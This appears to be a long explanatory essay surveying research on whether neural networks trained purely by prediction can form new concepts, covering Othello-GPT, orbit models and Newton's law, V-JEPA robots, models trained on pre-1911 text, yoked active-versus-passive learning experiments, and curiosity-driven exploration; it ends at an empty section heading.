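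An older result shows how much easier learning can become when the learner states its answer in a new form. Kearns and Valiant recount a theorem by Leonard Pitt and Valiant about rules with two alternatives, such as "the battery works if it has A and B, or if it has C and D". Learning such a rule from examples is NP-hard if the learner must state its answer in that form, so there is probably no efficient method. But the same rule can be written as a list of requirements: the battery needs A or C, A or D, B or C, and B or D. The rule is easy to learn in this form. If there are 100 possible ingredients, the learner starts with all 4,950 pairs and crosses out a pair whenever it sees a working battery with neither ingredient.

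This learner does well on random examples without choosing any tests. It succeeds because it writes the rule in a better form, which makes a whole family of problems easier, as a new concept should. Pitt and Valiant supplied that form, and their theorem doesn't explain how a learner could come up with such a form by itself.

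## What models have learned from prediction alone

Researchers have also tested whether a learner can find a new way of describing its data. They train a network to predict data that come from a hidden structure, never show it the structure itself, and then check whether the network has formed a representation of it.

### A board game without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and wrote each game as a list of the squares played. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square in the list. The lists included no description of the board or the colours of the discs.

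After training, the network's top guess was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Li and colleagues showed that it hadn't simply memorised games by training another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy still almost never chose an illegal move in games with that opening.

They then used a probe, a small separate model trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes when making a guess. The probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, against roughly 25% when the network was untrained. Next, they altered the activations so that the probe would read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's guesses shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game can produce. So the network was using its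 representation of the board to predict moves.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network sorts discs into those of the player about to move and those of the opponent. Li had designed the earlier probe on the assumption that the network sorted them into black and white. The scheme Nanda's team found, which nobody had suggested to the network, is simpler because the same rules apply on every turn.

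This is good evidence that prediction can produce a concept that isn't explicit in the data. But a new concept should also make further problems easier, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested that. It took networks that could already predict Othello moves and trained them on small new tasks, in which every board had a random label of 0 or 1 and the network had to learn the labels from examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for this consistency. An otherwise identical transformer that had never learned to predict moves scored 0.71. Four other types of network benefited from learning to predict, but none scored above 0.69.

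The networks tended to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves exactly right. That is understandable, because the original training rewarded only good guesses about the next move. A transformer can also look back at the entire list of moves each time, so it can work out only the part of the board it needs.

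### From Kepler to Newton

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with planets. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton explained the ellipses by a force,

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover. The question was whether a network trained to predict orbits would get as far as Newton.

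Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. In solar systems it hadn't seen before, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, using a small sample of true forces, but it did badly. They also searched for the formula that best matched its forces in each of five collections of solar systems, and found five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same kind of search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

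*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that bin 3,001 is next to bin 3,002. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't measure distances accurately can't compute 1/r². Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors.

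The new network predicted orbits well, but it used Kepler's method. When it received the last 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect). The R² for the force was only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only the last two positions, the R² for the force rose to 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

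The reason is that two positions are enough if you know the force. Over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a·Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. In the units Liu and colleagues used, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1. With Δt = 0.2, its path bends by 0.04 per step. At distance 2, the acceleration is a quarter as large and the path bends by 0.01. A network that sees only two positions has to work out this correction at every step. If it sees 100, it can fit a curve through them and continue the curve.

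The network that used ellipses made better predictions over long periods, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to small errors than a calculation from two. So ordinary training by prediction would favour Kepler's method. Newton's law is more useful because it applies to so much else, but training a network only to predict orbits doesn't reward that. Liu and colleagues had to steer the network towards forces by limiting it to two positions, and they chose that limit because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two.

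Their result still helps Ruthenis's argument in one way, because the assumption that the future depends only on the recent past is very general, and someone could try it in a new field without already knowing the answer. But every planet in their data orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn the role of the sun's mass in Newton's law.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the original network had learned a good deal about force and that the test had destroyed this knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment, but estimated the force from the network's activations with a simple probe that left its weights unchanged. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.45 when the same kind of probe used the raw positions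 instead. After the network received further training like that in the original study, the correlation using its activations was only 0.05. The stars in the further training data all had the same mass, and the network had lost much of its information about speed and distance.

Further training can also hide what a network failed to learn from prediction. Internò and colleagues tested networks on simulated supernova explosions, which none of them predicted well. The probe recovered almost nothing about the energy of the gas, with a correlation of about 0.2 at best. After further training, the correlation was 0.71, but the networks had presumably learned about the energy during that training.

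Both replies weaken the claim that the orbit network learned nothing about gravity, but they don't show that it learned Newton's law. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contains a 1/r² term, but it adds a leftover term involving the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies by the mass. More importantly, people had to train each probe on examples of the force, so they needed the concept of force before they could look for it in the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a fully autonomous AI physicist would need an additional mechanism to search the network for simple relationships. Ruthenis's plan has the same difficulty, since he wants people to search a world-model for concepts that nobody has thought of before.

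### Learning to experiment by watching

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network that learns only by watching, as the orbit network did, could later run useful experiments of its own. They compared this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about other people's experiments.

In one experiment, researchers simulated systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to set. A network learned to predict the expert's actions, without acting or receiving rewards itself. In all the training systems, D had no effect on E.

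Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in new systems in which D strongly influenced E. It set each variable, detected the effect of D, and used D to raise E, getting close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a signal marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

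In a further experiment, Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network had to intervene during the test rather than just watch, as you would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. The network had learned from other people's data how to find causes, but it still needed new data to find the causes in a new system.

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could also apply the same strategy to new cases after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations.

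These results count against the claim that only reward can teach a system how to investigate. But they don't show that invention is possible without an agent, because the trained network is itself an agent that chooses actions it has learned to predict will reach a goal. The experiment's designers also made the hardest choice for it by deciding which variables existed and marking the relevant ones, whereas a chemist with a failing battery has to work out what to measure.

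Models can also inherit bad habits of investigation. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models a puzzle from child psychology in which certain objects make a machine light up. The models did well when any one of those objects was enough, but often failed when the machine needed two at once, even when the evidence was just as strong. Adults make the same mistake, and GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned it from human writing.

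### A million hours of video

Text and game records consist of symbols that people chose. Video contains much more that nobody has described, so it is a better test of whether a model can learn concepts from prediction alone. Meta's V-JEPA learns by predicting a more abstract representation of the hidden parts of a video rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. A model of this kind is one component of a larger design by LeCun.

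In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA with a method that psychologists use on infants. They showed it pairs of videos, one of which showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and checked which video produced larger prediction errors. On one set of tests, V-JEPA's errors were larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. On a harder set, the figure was 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Without any labels, the model had learned something close to the idea that objects continue to exist when hidden, although it applied the idea unevenly.

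Its successor, V-JEPA 2 (2025), also controlled a robot. Meta's researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second, smaller network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and the commands that moved the arm. The second network learned to predict how a scene would change after a given command.

A person gives the system a photograph of the desired result. The program tries many sequences of commands in its world-model and compares each predicted outcome with the photograph. It carries out the first command of the best sequence, looks at the scene again, and repeats. In two laboratories whose robots were not in the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these tasks, people also had to supply photographs of intermediate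 steps, such as the object in the robot's grip.

The passive video made up more than 99.99% of the hours, and it taught the system what objects look like and how they tend to move. But it contained no robot commands, so the system had to learn what commands do from the 62 hours. For comparison, Octo, a system trained to imitate over a million robot recordings, succeeded in about 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. Octo differs from V-JEPA 2 in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the value of the video.

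V-JEPA 2.1 (2026) gives somewhat better evidence that improving passive learning makes a robot more capable. It changed how the network learns from video, and the robot's success rate at grasping objects rose by 20 percentage points.

The system didn't choose any of its training data. People operated the arm during the 62 hours, and what they tried determined what the network could learn about commands. The planner chooses between actions by their expected results, so it is an agent, though it never learned from reward. V-JEPA 2 therefore fits the view that an agent is needed to use a world-model but not to build one. However, moving a cup doesn't require inventing anything, and the planner searches only a few commands ahead.

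### Models that have read only old text

The most direct way to test whether prediction can lead to an invention is to train a model on text from before the invention and see whether the model can make it. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a demanding version of this test, which would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI (artificial general intelligence).

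*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that instructions such as telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. A model might avoid the word "spacetime" and still follow a line of argument because its training data included the argument's later success.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such knowledge can help. An open model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two theories was a reinterpretation of existing ideas. It chose correctly in 87% of trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48%, no better than guessing, when the researchers replaced them. It still chose correctly every time between Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's earlier theory of the ether, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable even when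 its symbols are renamed.

Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describe some of the largest.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | Various years from 1913 to 1946 |
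| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | About 22 billion | 1900 |

GPT-1900 comes from Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla to test whether a model could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes the results, drawing on a report in *Nature*. Hla described to the model phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in separate packets of energy, but the model didn't develop it further. In most attempts it failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting them properly.

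Hla gave the model a lot of help. For general relativity, he supplied the lift thought experiment, in which a person in a closed box can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the box is accelerating upwards. Einstein later called this the happiest thought of his life. Hla also gave a large hint by choosing the photoelectric effect, since physicists in 1900 had many other puzzles and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories.

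The model's training also went beyond prediction. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists four stages: general text, physics texts, examples of how to answer questions, and reinforcement learning for discovery. If the model had succeeded, the reinforcement learning might have been part of the reason.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, ask whether their model could anticipate later inventions, such as the helicopter and Turing's theory of computation, but they don't report a result. They did test whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. Each model saw some example programs in Python and had 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved only a few problems, and all their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie received a program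 that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the program to decode it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

That is probably the closest anyone has come to running Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra. Levine and colleagues think the decoding program suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But inverses are common in old mathematics books, so the model may have needed to learn only how to write them in Python. Larger models did slowly get better at the test.

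### Keeping later knowledge out

A single page about relativity in the training text could spoil a test of whether a model can discover it, and collections of old text contain a surprising amount of later writing. Libraries misdate some documents, and new editions of old books add introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that detects anachronistic phrases, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. According to 张, it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

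Another risk comes from transcribing the text with modern AI systems, which read old pages more accurately than older scanning programs but sometimes insert modern facts. All of talkie's sources were on paper, and the older programs make so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from their output as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raise this to 70%. Talkie's later training as a conversation partner also used a current Claude model as the judge, which influenced how talkie writes.

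The standard GPT-1900 had learned from some text written after 1900, so Hla trained another base model without that text and filtered the physics texts for anachronisms.

Researchers can check for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts text from after its cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that talkie's base model scores 1.14 bits per byte on text from before its cut-off and 1.61 on later text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. This 41% increase is almost the same as the increase for Llama 3.1, an ordinary modern model, on text from after its own cut-off. Yet talkie has learned about the United Nations, so an average over a large amount of text doesn't rule out individual leaks.

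### What a fair test would look like

No model trained only on old text has derived general relativity or quantum mechanics, and no existing experiment fairly tests whether one could. The 1911 cut-off is a slightly odd choice, because by then Einstein had already published special relativity and the comparison between gravity and acceleration, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces that he would need. A model trained on this work would still have to finish general relativity, but a model with a 1900 cut-off would also have to find the starting point.

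Most of the physics Einstein read was in German, but talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English text, so their training data includes little of it. A fair test would require training on the scientific journals in their original languages, with the equations transcribed correctly.

The test should also have an answer that is hard to reach by luck. In 1911, Einstein calculated that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory gives about 1.7. A model that copied from the literature of 1911 would give 0.83, so deriving 1.7 would be strong evidence that the model had gone beyond that literature.

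Researchers would have to choose their prompts in advance and report every attempt. Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance of producing a phrase that sounds like quantum theory. In 1,000 answers, it will produce about two, and a reader who knows modern physics will pick them out, which would make the discovery partly the reader's.

The most useful experiment for the dispute between Ruthenis and Byrnes would vary how much help the model gets. At the first level, researchers would give it the lift thought experiment. At the second, they would give it a list of twenty unexplained observations, including some that led nowhere, such as the N-rays that French physicists reported in 1903, which turned out not to exist. At the third, they would only ask it to improve physics. A model that succeeded with the lift but not with the list would be able to reach the concepts but would still need someone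 to choose the problem. Comparing a base model with a copy trained by reward would show whether the reward had helped the model choose problems.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also recommends tests in artificial worlds. Researchers would invent a world with its own hidden laws and see whether a system could find a simple theory of it. No old document could contain the answer, and the researchers could generate as much data as they liked. The orbit study was a small test of this kind, but its hidden law was already well known.

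For now, failure is only weak evidence against prediction as a method. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that prediction is enough for such discoveries. If it is, you expect a very capable model to pass the test 80% of the time, but a model as small as GPT-1900 only 2% of the time. If prediction isn't enough, no model will pass. When the small model fails, your estimate should fall from 50% to 49.5%. If the very capable model failed instead, it should fall to about 17%.

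Levine and colleagues have built a useful comparison model with the same design as talkie but modern training data. If the modern model can't do the calculations of general relativity even after training on hundreds of explanations of it, talkie can't be expected to invent the theory. The modern model does better than talkie on standard tests, even on questions that someone in 1930 could have answered, probably in part because its training text is cleaner.

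Models trained on historical text may improve quickly. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far behind current ones, which learn from many times as much text. People didn't write that much before 1911, so a fair test at that scale may have to wait for methods that learn more from each page.

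## Comparisons of learners that choose with learners that do not

None of the models trained on old text chose their training data, so their failures can't show whether choosing would have helped. Yoked comparisons can test this directly by giving a passive learner the data that an active learner chose.

Adding a third learner that receives random data lets researchers measure two effects separately. For example, the active learner might answer 80% of questions correctly, the yoked learner 70%, and the learner with random data 60%. The ten-point gap between the two passive learners comes from better data, and any learner could gain those points from a copy of the active learner's records. Only a learner that chooses its own data gains the other ten points, which separate the active learner from the yoked one.

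An ideal learner would gain nothing from having made the choices itself. Let h be a hypothesis, x₁ to xₜ the tests, and y₁ to yₜ their results. Then

P(h | all tests and results) ∝ P(h) · P(y₁ | x₁, h) · … · P(yₜ | xₜ, h).

The chooser's reasons for picking each test don't appear in the formula, because the chooser based its picks on earlier results that the onlooker has also seen. If both start with the same beliefs, they also finish with the same ones. So if a yoked learner falls behind, either the learners have some limitation, such as a short memory, or their data weren't the same.

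This changes if the chooser knows more than the onlooker, because the choice is then evidence too. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. Children whom an adult had deliberately taught one function explored less and found fewer of the others. They seem to have assumed that a teacher who knew of other functions would have demonstrated those too. Teaching helped the children learn one function quickly but narrowed the possibilities they considered.

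### The kitten carousel

The best-known yoked comparison is a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein with ten pairs of kittens. They raised the kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit, striped cylinder. One kitten of each pair wore a harness and walked around a central post. Bars and chains transmitted its movements to a gondola, which carried the other kitten along an equivalent path. Both kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only one controlled what they saw.

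Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a narrow bridge between two sheets of glass. A patterned surface lay just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. The active kittens consistently stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive kittens chose the two sides about equally often. The passive kittens also did not stretch out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a table. They caught up after two days of running free in a lit room.

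Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. A later experiment by Hein and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the carousel had made the passive kittens reluctant to move. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it, and it later passed the tests only when it used the eye it had walked with.

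But the passive kittens may also have been bored. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues had kittens that couldn't walk around watch toy cars race on a track. These kittens learned to avoid the deep side, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention did not. Walking was therefore not needed to learn this, though attention may not be the whole explanation, because the kittens that watched the cars could still move their heads. Hein later suggested that eye movements provide an inborn link between vision and movement.

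The two kittens on the carousel also received different data. When the active kitten moved its legs, its view changed accordingly. The passive kitten could move its legs too, but its view changed only when the active kitten walked. No method of learning could have taught it from this data how its own steps would affect what it saw.

A related experiment suggests that this mattered more than choosing. Held and Herschel Mikaelian had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to compensate, but those who steered themselves in a wheelchair did not, although they too chose where to go. Other laboratories had trouble repeating some of Held's results, and a few found that people could adapt to prisms without moving at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field thought that moving oneself helps but isn't necessary.

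So the carousel is poor evidence that a world-model needs an agent to choose its data. It is better evidence that a learner needs records linking actions to their effects. V-JEPA 2's world-model, for example, learned what a robot arm's commands did even though people operated the arm.

### People who pick their own examples

Experiments with adults can come closer to giving both kinds of learner the same information. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) compared people who selected examples with people who received them, including yoked participants who saw exactly what someone else had selected. In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank repeated the experiment online and extended it.

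Participants had to learn which of two channels a television antenna would receive. In the easier version, the channel depended on one feature of the antenna, either its size or its angle, and in the harder version on a combination of the two. Active participants adjusted an antenna on the screen and pressed a key to see its channel, while passive participants saw antennas that a computer had generated at random. Everyone then classified new antennas without help.

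With the easier rule, active participants did better than those who saw random examples by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original experiment. People who tested antennas closer to the true boundary between the channels also classified new antennas more accurately, as expected from the threshold problem.

But yoked participants did worse than active ones, even though they had seen the same antennas. In the original study, yoked participants did no better than those who saw random examples. In these experiments, then, most of the benefit of choosing examples went to the person who chose them.

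Markant and Gureckis attribute this to people choosing examples that test their own current hypothesis. Suppose the true boundary is at size 350. Anna thinks it is at 300, so she tests an antenna of size 310 and expects channel 2. She gets channel 1 and moves her boundary up. Ben, who is watching, thinks the boundary is at 400, so he expected channel 1 and sees no reason to change his mind. A test at 390 would have corrected him, but Anna had no reason to run it. An ideal learner in Ben's place would keep track of every possible boundary and learn as much from Anna's test as she did, but a person who considers one hypothesis at a time needs tests that suit that hypothesis.

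Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, note that people who control what they study can concentrate on what they don't yet know, but may also remember the material better. A yoked experiment that finds only a difference in test scores can't fully separate these explanations. MacDonald and Frank did make passive participants click on each channel label, so they had at least looked at it.

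Choosing helps less when people have the wrong idea of what they are looking for, as when a chemist tests only the additive but fires depend on its ratio to the salt. Markant and Gureckis found no benefit with the harder rule, apparently because people tended to test one feature at a time. MacDonald and Frank did find a benefit with that rule, so the limits of the effect remain uncertain. David Klahr and Milena Nigam found that primary-school children who explored on their own were less successful at learning how to run a controlled experiment than children who were taught directly.

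MacDonald and Frank also tested whether the order matters. Some people saw a block of random examples and then chose a block of their own, while others did the reverse. Those who began with random examples improved more and chose more informative antennas. Any amount of choosing was better than none, but two blocks of choosing were only marginally better than one. Passive experience seems to have given people the rough idea of the problem that they needed to ask good questions. This fits a moderate version of Ruthenis's view, in which prediction provides most of the concepts and choosing comes later.

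People don't choose as the standard formulas recommend, either. In Markant, Settles and Gureckis's *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, people preferred examples that would decide between two possibilities to examples that left every possibility open. Suppose each antenna receives one of three channels. An antenna equally likely to receive either of two channels has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and one equally likely to receive any of the three has about 1.58 bits. A rule that always tests the most uncertain item would pick the second antenna, but these results suggest that people would often pick the first. That may be sensible for someone who can compare only two hypotheses at once.

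### Two networks and one player

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the carousel experiment to neural networks. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned to play Atari games. Only one played during training, and both learned from its recorded moves, screens and rewards, in the same batches and order. Each network also played on its own in periodic tests of what it had learned.

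Across 57 games, the passive network generally did much worse than the active one, and in some it hardly learned to play. After 100 million steps, the two networks chose different best moves in more than three quarters of situations on average. Unlike the passive kittens, the passive network had access to every move and its result.

Each network estimates the total future reward for every possible move and usually plays the move with the highest estimate. Suppose moving left is really worth 10 and moving right 8. The active network has learned this and nearly always moves left, so the recordings contain very few moves to the right. The passive network may estimate 10 for left but 11 for right, because it has generalised badly from other situations. When it plays, it always moves right. It then earns 2 points less and enters parts of the game that the recordings barely cover, where its estimates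 are even less reliable. If the active network made the same mistake, it would try moving right, receive 8, and correct its estimate.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. The networks learn partly from their own estimates of later rewards, so an early error might lead to larger ones. But when the passive network learned from the active network's estimates instead, the gap shrank only a little. More training on the same recordings made the passive network worse. It did better relative to the active network when the active network made more random moves, because the recordings then covered more of the alternatives.

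In a harsher test, they trained one network until it played well and then made an exact copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy went on learning from the original's games. In all but the easiest games, the copy's play quickly got worse. This happened even when the copy learned only to predict the scores that actually followed each move. It predicted scores well for typical moves but badly misjudged some rare moves.

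That last result matters more than the low scores to the question of whether prediction needs an agent. A passive learner can be accurate about the data it received and still be a bad basis for decisions, because choosing the option that looks best tends to select options it overrates. Its predictions need to be right about the moves it would make, which may differ from those somebody else made. The active network's moves, like Anna's tests, corrected its own mistakes but not the onlooker's.

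The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that an agent generally needs some experience of its own to learn to act.

That claim now looks too strong. By 2021, other researchers had already trained good players from much larger collections of recorded games. Ostrovski and colleagues, whose networks drew on only the latest million steps at any time, thought the amount of data explained the difference. Another solution is to lower a network's estimates of the value of moves that are rare in the data. In 2022, Aviral Kumar and colleagues used such a method to train a single network on recordings of 40 Atari games, and it could outperform the recorded play even when that play was poor. Lampinen's network, which learned to experiment by watching an expert, also acted well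 without practice. It copied the expert's choices instead of estimating the value of every alternative, so it had less chance to overrate a move the expert never made.

A passive learner can therefore learn to act if its data are broad enough, or if it discounts its predictions about unfamiliar options. But discounting them hinders invention, because a system that avoids whatever is rare in its data will seldom suggest a battery unlike the ones people have already built. Someone has to test such a battery to find out whether it is promising or only looks promising because of an error in the model.

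### Exploring to train a world-model

The Atari networks learned to act, but exploration can also collect data for a model that only predicts. In an early example, *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues put a simulated agent in a room with one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders, which it could push or twist when it was close enough. One network, the world-model, learned to infer an action from images taken before and after it. Another network learned to predict the world-model's errors, and the agent favoured actions with large predicted errors.

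The agent first learned how its own movements changed its view. Once it could predict those changes well, it turned to the objects, and its average error rose again because objects were harder to predict. With two objects in the room, a version that looked further ahead began to bring them together and play with both.

For comparison, Haber and colleagues trained the same kind of world-model on the experience of an agent that acted at random. That agent was close enough to an object to push it in only 0.4% of frames, against 61% for the curious agent. When there was an object to interact with, the curious agent's world-model identified the force on it correctly 51.1% of the time, against 42.1% for the random agent's. The difference was small for twisting forces (43.2% against 41.3%). When there was no object, the two world-models identified the agent's forward motion about equally well (95.3%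 and 96.0%), because random behaviour had also provided plenty of data about moving around an empty room.

The curious agent's network was also more useful for a task it had never trained on. A simple classifier using its activations identified which of 16 shapes was in view 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the random agent's network. Training with two objects raised these figures to 39.7% for the version of the curious agent that looked further ahead and 16.1% for the random agent. But Haber and colleagues didn't train another network on the curious agent's recordings, so they couldn't tell whether a network that didn't choose its data would have learned as much.

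Savov, Kazemi and colleagues, in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025), come closer to answering that. Their world-model predicts the next frames of old video games from earlier frames and the player's commands. They first trained it on random play from many games. They then trained an explorer for each of three games, with the model's uncertainty about the next frames as its only reward. The explorer learned to move forward and get past obstacles, because new scenery was hard to predict. Savov and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 10,000 sessions of the explorer's play and another on 10,000 sessions of random play.

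They measured in decibels how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones. An increase of 10 decibels means the average squared error is ten times smaller.

| Game | After random play | After the explorer's play | Approximate reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.82 | 33.61 | 3.8 times |
| Super Mario Bros. | 34.85 | 37.77 | 2.0 times |
| Smurfs | 22.16 | 29.53 | 5.5 times |

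The model trained on the explorer's play also responded more accurately to commands. Savov and colleagues tested this by replacing the player's real command with a random one, which would not change the predictions of a model that does not use commands. In Adventure Island II, predictions got worse by 2.09 decibels for the model trained on the explorer's play and by 1.24 decibels for the model trained on random play.

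The improvement came from better data. The model's earlier uncertainty had guided the explorer, but the explorer finished collecting before this round of training began, so the model learned passively from a fixed set of recordings.

A model with no earlier training also learned from the explorer's recordings. In Adventure Island II, it predicted frames slightly better than the pretrained model with extra random play, scoring 28.33 to 27.04 in a faster version of the test. In Super Mario Bros., it predicted them slightly worse, and it responded less well to commands in both games. So a model can benefit from data chosen for another model, but it may still need the broad experience that the other model already had.

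The test recordings came from a skilled agent trained on the games' own rewards, and it reached places that a random player rarely reaches. The comparison therefore partly measures how far each collector got in the game. Getting further is still an advantage, because random play near the start can't show what the later scenery looks like.

But the collector may not need to be curious. On another game, CoinRun, Savov and colleagues collected data with an agent that was trying to win. Training on its play instead of random play raised the score for frames from 31.66 to 34.44 on recordings of a trained player. They didn't directly compare a curious collector with a goal-driven one, so these results don't establish whether a system should explore in order to learn or in pursuit of some other goal. They do show that people who run a passive learner should care a great deal about who or what collected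 its data.

### The attraction to noise

An agent that looks for its own prediction errors can get stuck, like the system that would watch coin tosses forever. Haber and colleagues call this the white-noise problem, and their own design was open to it. If the agent pushes an object straight down into the floor, the object doesn't move, so the images before and after are identical however hard the push. The world-model can't work out the force from them and will never improve at doing so, which gives an agent that seeks errors a reason to keep pushing. Haber and colleagues tried a version that predicted a compressed summary of the next image, but weren't sure that it solved the problem.

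Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the failure in 2018 with a virtual maze. They put a television on one wall and gave the agent a button that switched it to a random picture. The agent couldn't predict the pictures, and this drastically slowed its progress in finding the goal, though some agents eventually learned to reach it. Savov's explorer has the same weakness in principle, since it also seeks uncertainty of any kind, but old video games probably contain too little randomness for this to matter much.

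One remedy is to train several copies of the world-model and reward the agent when they disagree. Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed this in 2019. Suppose the television shows red or blue at random. After some experience, five copies all give red a probability of 0.5, so they are uncertain but agree. An unfamiliar door is different. The five copies might give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 that it will open. The average is also 0.5, so an agent that sought uncertainty would find the door and the television equally attractive. The disagreement can be measured as

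disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is again entropy. For the television, this is 1 − 1 = 0. For the door, it is about 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. After the agent has tried the door a few times, the copies will agree about it too, and the agent will move on. This is an estimate of the expected information gain, and it works only if the copies really do differ about what they haven't learned and agree about what can't be learned. Copies that all generalise in the same wrong way will agree with each other, and the agent will pass over something it could have learned.

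People seem to have a milder form of the same weakness. Entropic Thoughts' *Confusing Uncertainty For Information* discusses another experiment by Markant and Gureckis, in which people learning by themselves preferred unpredictable observations to informative ones. A goal offers some protection, because someone who wants a better battery has no use for the next picture on the television. But it helps only if the learner can tell which observations are relevant to the battery, and a learner can mistake an erratic test cell for a discovery for quite a long time.

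## Language models that choose what to read and think

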